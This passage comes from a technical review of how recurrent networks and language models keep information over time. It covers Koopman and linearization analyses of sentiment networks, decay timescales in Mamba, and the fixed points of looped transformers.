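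Another of their results fits either explanation. When they applied the readout to only the part of the state in the two positive modes, the output was below 0.5 for all 64 reviews, and when they used the two negative modes instead, it was above 0.5 for all 64. The network could produce this pattern by keeping separate totals of positive and negative words, with the balance between them determining the classification, or by having offsets in the two directions that are the same for every review.

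The exact eigenvalues also depend on the basis used to represent the states. Switching from the original basis to a Fourier basis changed the main eigenvalues by 0.02 on average, enough to shorten a 100-token memory to 33 tokens. Switching to principal components changed them by only 0.003, but even that would shorten the negative pair's time constant from 172 tokens to about 113.

### What the fitted matrix predicts

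The matrix reproduced more than 99% of the network's classifications, with a relative error of 0.095. An earlier version of the paper, *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models* (Naiman and Azencot, 2021), defines this error with squared lengths. Taking the square root gives about 31%, roughly three times the 10% error reported for the fixed-point method in 2019. A supplementary comparison gives a squared error of 0.035, or about 19% after taking the square root. The studies used different architectures and datasets, and the fitted matrix has a harder task because it predicts the next state without receiving the next word as input.

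The high agreement on classifications is weak evidence of how the network processes a whole review. For each prediction, the matrix starts from the network's true state one token earlier, which already contains nearly all the evidence. Copying that state unchanged might give almost the same agreement. The matrix also can't replace the network over several words, because it doesn't take words as input. After "not", for example, it would predict the same future states whether the next word was "good" or "bad".

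Naiman and Azencot used two short reviews to show that linear dynamics can distinguish texts with the same words in a different order. Review A is "not bad and very good" and review B is "very bad and not good". The table gives the state's position along the first principal component after each word, where higher values are more positive. The "leaky total" columns, added for comparison, come from a rule that keeps 65% of its total at each word and adds a fixed weight for the new word.

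| Words (A / B) | A: network | A: fitted matrix | A: leaky total | B: network | B: fitted matrix | B: leaky total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not / very | −0.72 | −0.28 | −0.71 | 1.48 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| bad / bad | −1.08 | −0.59 | −1.11 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| and / and | −0.44 | 0.00 | −0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| very / not | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.79 | −0.90 | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| good / good | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.57 | −0.24 | −0.42 |

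The fitted matrix ends on the correct side for both reviews, but so does the leaky total, with a starting value of 0.6 and weights of −1.1 for "not", +1.1 for "very", −0.65 for "bad", +0.25 for "and" and +0.1 for "good". The leaky total contains no negation and distinguishes the reviews only because later words count for more. Seven adjustable numbers can easily fit ten values, so this doesn't show that the network works this way. But since a method without negation gets both reviews right, the example can't establish whether the network represents the meaning of "not bad". In the network's own path, "bad" after "not" moves the state further to the negative side.

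The GRU's test accuracy of about 87% is another reason for caution. It is slightly below that of the 2019 bag-of-words model, so this GRU may make little use of negation. The mode that highlights "not bad" would be more informative in a network whose accuracy clearly drops when the words are shuffled.

Naiman and Azencot report that their method outperformed fixed-point analysis on a copying task, in which a network had to reproduce three characters after 30 blanks. For sentiment, they compared their modes with the published line attractor. Applying both methods to the same GRU would show whether the slow modes found by each method point in the same directions and respond to the same words.

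### Koopman functions for finding boundaries

Koopman analysis can also keep the nonlinear functions that a single fitted matrix leaves out. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) used a neural network to learn such functions and find separatrices, the boundaries between basins of attraction. Separatrices show how far one can push the state before it settles somewhere else, which the locations of the fixed points don't show.

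For a continuous-time system $\dot h = f(h)$, they look for a function $\psi$ that grows exponentially as the state moves:

$$\nabla\psi(h)\cdot f(h) = \lambda\,\psi(h), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

A state on the separatrix never reaches either attractor, and a suitable $\psi$ stays at zero there. For $\dot h = h - h^3$, which has attractors at −1 and 1, one solution with $\lambda = 1$ is $\psi(h) = h/\sqrt{|1-h^2|}$. It is zero at the separatrix, $h = 0$, and its magnitude grows without limit as $h$ approaches either attractor.

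The equation also has misleading solutions that are zero throughout one basin. Multiplying $\psi$ by a function that is 0 in that basin and 1 in the other gives such a solution. Dabholkar and Barak therefore add a loss term that favours functions with an average near zero, so that $\psi$ tends to change sign between basins. When there are several boundaries, they combine several functions, each trained on samples near a different part of the separatrix.

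They tested the method on a 64-unit vanilla RNN that stored one binary value. To check the boundary, they drew curves between the two attractors, ran the network from 100 points along each curve, and recorded where the final state changed. The zeros of $\psi$ closely matched these crossings. They then used $\psi$ to find the smallest push that would take a state to the boundary, which was smaller than the push needed to reach it by heading straight for the other attractor.

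This would not help with an ideal line attractor, which has no separate basins along its length. It might suit the intent-detection networks, where the search found several attractors with saddles between them. But a boundary calculated without input shows where the state would settle if the text stopped, and later words may still move the state across that boundary.

### How the methods compare

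All four methods look for structure in the whole hidden state, unlike the maps of single-unit timescales in language models. They differ in what they need and in how well researchers have tested their results.

| Method | What it needs | Scope | Input | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization around slow points | Update rule and visited states | Local: different modes at each slow point | Input Jacobian | Removing modes or the modifier subspace disrupted negation and emphasis |
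| JSLDS | Training or retraining the network with a second network | Local, with an expansion point for every state | Input Jacobian at the expansion point | None on text |
| Naiman and Azencot's matrix | Saved states only | One set of modes for all the states in a sample | Left out of the fit | Readout applied to selected modes, with no change to the state during reading |
| Dabholkar and Barak's eigenfunctions | Update rule, samples of the state space and training | Global in principle, but dependent on where the samples lie | Constant or zero | Calculated pushes crossed boundaries in memory tasks |

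Fitting a matrix to saved states is the easiest method because it requires neither derivatives nor retraining. It can reveal slow patterns worth investigating, but it mixes the network's dynamics with the statistics of the text. Linearization avoids this by calculating the effects of the state and the input word separately, which matters when studying what the network itself remembers.

Linearization also has the strongest experimental support for its account of negation, from Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's removal tests. The same kind of test would work for the Koopman mode that highlights "not bad". One would subtract the state's component in that mode after every word, let the GRU continue from the altered state, and compare its scores for "bad", "not bad", "good" and "not good". If the mode carries negation, the effect of "not" on the next word should shrink, while "good" and "bad" alone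 should keep most of their effects. Removing other modes with equally large components would be the control.

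## State-space and looped language models

Transformers replaced LSTMs as the standard language models, but recurrence has since returned in two forms. State-space models such as Mamba recur through the text, updating a state once per token as an LSTM does. Looped models are transformers that recur through depth, applying the same block of layers several times to the same tokens before predicting the next one. Farid draws a similar distinction and notes that a pass through the layers has few steps, so terms such as "attractor" and "Lyapunov exponent" need finite-time versions there.

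Several architectures related to Mamba, including RWKV and xLSTM, also process text token by token. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), RWKV models have up to 14 billion parameters, and xLSTM adds exponential gates and a matrix-valued memory to the LSTM. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Mamba models with 8 billion parameters matched transformers on standard tests when the prompts had no worked examples, but did worse at copying text.

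### A linear update with a changing decay

Each state-space layer has the update

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$. In Mamba, the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on that input, but no tanh or other nonlinear function acts on the old state. Two steps therefore combine into one step of the same form:

$$h_2 = A_2A_1h_0 + (A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2).$$

A computer can combine neighbouring steps in this way all along a text at once, which makes training much faster than in an LSTM.

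The linear form also simplifies the analysis because the layer's recurrent Jacobian is exactly $A_t$, with no Taylor expansion needed. In Mamba this matrix is diagonal, so each component of the state is a mode whose decay factor is the corresponding diagonal entry. *State Space Models are Strong Text Rerankers* (2024) notes that Mamba-2 makes all the diagonal entries of a transition equal.

If every decay factor is below 1, a layer with constant input settles at a single point. It has no line of true fixed points, so any running total it stores fades, at best slowly, as in the chaos-free network that Laurent and von Brecht designed.

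Mamba's decay factors change with its input. For one component of the state, the factor is $e^{\Delta_t a}$, where $a$ is a learned negative number and $\Delta_t$ is a positive timestep that the layer computes from the input (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026, *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*). A longer timestep erases more of the old state and gives the new input more weight, so the timestep works like a gate.

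Suppose a word adds 1 to one such channel, which normally has a decay factor of 0.99. Fifty tokens later, the input lowers the factor to 0.2 for one token. The table shows how much of the word's contribution remains.

| Tokens since the word | Factor always 0.99 | Factor 0.2 at token 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 49 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.074 |

That one token causes as much forgetting as 160 ordinary ones, and in Mamba its timestep would be 160 times as long. At each of the other 99 tokens, the transition gives a time constant of 99.5 tokens. Multiplying the factors along the text gives the correct effective time constant for this stretch, 38 tokens. Using their mean, 0.982, at every token would leave 0.16 after 100 tokens, more than twice the true value. A word that arrives after the switch still fades at the ordinary rate.

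### From one layer to a stack

Stacking layers changes how long a word's effect lasts, even if every decay factor is constant. For example, suppose two channels in successive layers both have a factor of 0.9, and the upper one receives the lower one's state as its input. A word that adds 1 to the lower channel contributes $(k+1)\,0.9^k$ to the upper one $k$ tokens later. This contribution first grows almost fourfold, then falls to 37% of its initial size after 46 tokens, compared with 9.5 tokens in a single channel.

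The layers of a real model also mix their channels nonlinearly, so one stored quantity can multiply another. Two such layers could implement the two-variable model of negation from an earlier section. A fast channel in the lower layer could hold a fading trace of "not", the mixing step could use the trace to reverse the value of "good", and a slow channel in the upper layer could add the result to a running total. The decay factors would show that the model has a fast memory and a slow one, but not that the fast one controls what enters the slow one.

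The decay factors in a Mamba model constrain its stability. Suppose two copies of the model read the same text from different starting states, and every decay factor stays below some limit less than 1. The bottom layers receive the same inputs, so the difference between their states shrinks to zero. The next layers then receive nearly the same inputs and converge too, and so on up the stack. Such a model cannot be chaotic while it reads a given text, although a difference may grow for a while in the upper layers before it fades.

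### Time constants in trained models

Yamamoto and colleagues measured the timesteps in the 24-layer model Mamba-130M as it read stories. In many layers the timestep rose sharply at the start of a sentence, so these layers forgot more of the previous sentence. Chien and colleagues saw a similar loss of context after a full stop in an LSTM. Mamba's layers 16 and 17 responded much less to sentence boundaries, and their timesteps tended to get shorter as the story went on.

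These two layers also had more entries of $e^a$ near 0.5, while the entries for the whole model clustered near zero. A value of 0.5 corresponds to a memory of 1.4 tokens if the timestep is 1, but 144 tokens if it is 0.01. The eigenvalues in such a plot can therefore rank the memory spans of channels that share a timestep, but converting them to tokens requires knowing the timestep.

To test whether the layers matter for long memory, Yamamoto and colleagues put a six-digit number at the start of a text, followed it with filler sentences, and asked the model to repeat the number. They disabled the state-space part of one layer at a time. Disabling it in layer 17 reduced accuracy to zero even for texts of 600 tokens, and disabling it in layer 16 left accuracy only a little above 10% at 800 tokens. But disabling it in layer 0 also reduced accuracy to zero, and they acknowledge that such layers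 may simply be essential for processing text in general.

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) ran a more specific test in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*. They gave Falcon Mamba 7B a list of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked for the object of one of them. The model remembered the first and last facts better than those in the middle. To find the channels that preserve the first fact, they multiplied the transitions along the whole list, as in the example above, and picked channels in which more than 70% of the state components kept at least 70% of their value. Retaining 70% of a component's value over their longest lists, of 128 facts, would require an effective time constant of more than 1,000 tokens, about the same as the slowest mode of the Yelp sentiment LSTM.

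Only a small share of channels passed, mostly in a few layers. When Airlangga and colleagues set these channels' transitions to zero at the first fact, recall of that fact dropped sharply, whereas doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. This is good causal evidence that Mamba stores early information in slow channels. But the task required the model to keep one item intact, whereas a sentiment classifier has to keep adding to a total.

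Most of Mamba's memory may be short. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) reports that in trained Mamba-2 models, most heads, which are groups of channels with a common decay, had similar fast timescales. It proposes spreading the timescales out, much as Mahto and colleagues did in an LSTM. The measured timescales come from the learned weights and leave out the changing timestep, so individual tokens could still slow or speed up the decay. A few slow channels could also matter a great deal. Not all state-space layers have a cluster of fast timescales. In S4, an older layer with fixed transitions, the eigenvalues started with absolute values close to 1, which means slow decay, and stayed there during training, according to *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025).

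*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) studies which words Mamba's hidden states retain, which the decay factors do not show. It trains a second network to reconstruct the input text from those states. Tokens missing from the reconstruction are probably hard to recover from the state, although the second network may also have failed to learn how to decode them.

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, measured the dimension of a model's whole recurrent state. The model has 130 million parameters and a single recurrent layer, with a nonlinear update and a separate matrix memory. Its state has 2,496 components and a participation ratio of 398. Accounting for 90% of the variance took 1,131 principal components, compared with two or three in the Yelp sentiment LSTM. This fits the expectation that predicting the next word takes many more dimensions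 than judging a review.

The state's content faded over tens of tokens, while the matrix memory lasted longer. Six of the memory's 15 heads had time constants of 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine ranged from 5 to 322. Wang trained one network per configuration and did not remove the slow heads, so it is unclear whether the model uses them for long-range predictions. The state's high dimension does not rule out a line within it along which activity changes slowly.

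### Repeating a block on the same tokens

In a looped model, the text stays still while the state changes. If $e$ is the representation of all the tokens in the context and $r$ counts passes through the repeated block, the update is

$$h_{r+1} = R(h_r, e).$$

Each token has its own state, and attention lets these states affect one another. Supplying $e$ again at every pass is called input injection.

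Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four trained models for 128 passes on 256 grade-school maths problems and measured how far the state at each pass was from the state at the last. Three of the models quickly approached fixed points: Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to a looped model. Ouro, the only one without input injection, kept drifting.

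The block contains several layers, and the state changes from one layer to the next even after it has converged across passes. Suppose the block applies $B_1$ and then $B_2$, and a state $X$ satisfies $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$. The intermediate state $Y = B_1(X)$ then satisfies $B_1(B_2(Y)) = Y$, so it also recurs on every pass. The network therefore repeats the same cycle of states on every pass, and its state appears constant only when observed after the same layer each time.

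Blayney and colleagues also checked Huginn and the converted Llama, but not Ouro, for tokens whose states never settled, using all the maths problems in the test set. In Huginn, some tokens' states followed an orbit from pass to pass, and others kept moving in one direction. Without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the problem), about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. A long prompt that gave the model a persona raised the share to 0.14%, and 2.81% of problems then contained at least one such token. In the converted Llama, the share rounded to zero.

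These percentages depend on a loose criterion that Blayney and colleagues tuned by eye. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state in at least 90% of the passes. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, so a small orbit could pass as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues warn that the exact figures vary with the settings, but unsettled tokens were rare under all the settings they tried.

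Whether the state settles affects how a model behaves when it runs for more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 passes, using a single number $\rho$ to multiply the state carried over from the previous pass. At $\rho = 0.25$ the model remained stable up to 128 passes, whereas at $\rho = 1$ its states kept growing and its predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

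### Solving for the fixed point directly

If the passes converge to a fixed point, a model can calculate that point without following every step. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) built their Attractor Models on this idea in *Solve the Loop*. The paper cites the convergence found by Blayney and colleagues as motivation, but it describes convergence as a general property of looped models and does not mention Ouro's drift.

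An ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes an output vector $y_0$ for each token. A second and usually smaller network $T$ then refines the proposal until it finds a $y^*$ with

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0).$$

For example, let $T(y, y_0) = 0.5y + y_0$ with $y_0 = 1$. Applying $T$ repeatedly from $y = 1$ gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. The step length is 0.5 at $y = 1$ and 0.25 at $y = 1.5$, and extending this linear trend to a step of zero gives $y = 2$ directly. The solver in Attractor Models, Anderson acceleration, similarly extrapolates from several recent steps. It stops when the remaining step is small relative to the state, or after a maximum number of iterations.

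Training does not need to store the intermediate steps, because the derivative of a fixed point depends only on the network at that point. If $J$ is the derivative of $T$ with respect to $y$, the exact gradient contains the factor $(I - J^{\top})^{-1}$. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad replace this factor with the identity to save time. In the example, the exact factor is 2 and the approximation is 1. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, the exact factor would be 100, so the approximation is much better for modes that settle fast than for slow ones.

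Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that an Attractor Model with 770 million parameters outperformed a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as many tokens. During training, the backbone's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, until the solver could be removed with little loss in performance. They call this equilibrium internalization. The refinement network therefore seems to serve partly to train the backbone.

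### A finished computation instead of a memory

The fixed points of looped models and Attractor Models serve a different purpose from the slow points of a sentiment classifier. The classifier's line attractor preserves evidence from words it has already read, whereas a looped model with input injection receives its whole input at every pass. If the update $y \leftarrow 0.5y + x$ is repeated, $y$ settles at $2x$ from any starting value, but if $x is then set to zero, $y$ halves at every pass and the information about $x$ disappears. A running total, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, keeps each input after receiving it once.

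A memory therefore needs some eigenvalues close to 1, while a computation that should end soon needs all of them well below 1, so that its starting point stops affecting the result. Huginn starts from random numbers, and any lasting memory of them would only add noise to its predictions.

The fixed point can still contain information about earlier text. In "not good", the state for "good" may well represent the negated meaning after a few passes, because attention gives it access to "not" at every pass. The sentiment GRU instead has to keep information about "not" in its hidden state until it processes "good".

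### Slow directions in an ordinary transformer

Some information also persists from token to token in transformers that have neither kind of recurrence. A preliminary experiment posted on a research forum in 2026 examined the residual stream, the vector for each token that successive layers add to, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on 5,000 web documents. For many directions in this space, the experimenter measured the timescale, in tokens, over which the projection stayed correlated with itself. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the persistence above that of random directions. Shuffling the tokens reduced the 90th-percentile timescale of the fitted directions from 17 tokens to 1.

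The 31 slow directions overlapped by only 9% with the 31 directions of greatest variance, so PCA alone would again have been misleading. The slow directions mostly seemed to track the style, formatting or source of a web page. The experimenter stresses that the result covers one model, one layer and one collection of texts, and that the labels are rough. The result also does not show that the directions hold anything like a running total. A quantity that is constant throughout a document, such as its style, will look persistent even if attention recomputes it at every token. Shifting the state along a slow direction, the test suggested earlier for LSTM language models, could distinguish a stored quantity from a recomputed one.

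### Testing the sentiment account in newer models

The experiments on Mamba support only the most general part of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' account of sentiment, that slow modes preserve information from early in a text. Direct tests of sentiment or negation in trained Mamba, RWKV or xLSTM models are hard to find, and none of the studies above includes one. It is an open question whether positive and negative words push a slow channel in opposite directions in these models, whether the resulting states form a line, and whether "not" briefly changes the effect of the next word. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of language models has concentrated on transformers, which may be one reason such tests are hard to find.

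*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes edits that steer a model's output towards a chosen target. Editing both the residual stream and the recurrent state of Mamba-2 succeeded in 333 of 335 cases, and editing the recurrent state alone also had an effect. One could use similar edits to shift a slow channel midway through a review and check whether the model's judgement changes.

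To study negation in Mamba, one could compare the update that "good" adds to each layer's state, $B_t x_t$, after "not" and after a neutral word. In the bottom layer, this update can depend only on the current word and any immediate neighbours that the layer mixes in beforehand. If the update to a slow channel in a higher layer changes sign after "not", and removing a fast channel in a lower layer restores the usual sign, Mamba would have a version of the GRU's mechanism spread over several layers. In a looped model, one could track the state for "good" across passes and block its attention to "not" at different passes to find out when the model combines the two words.
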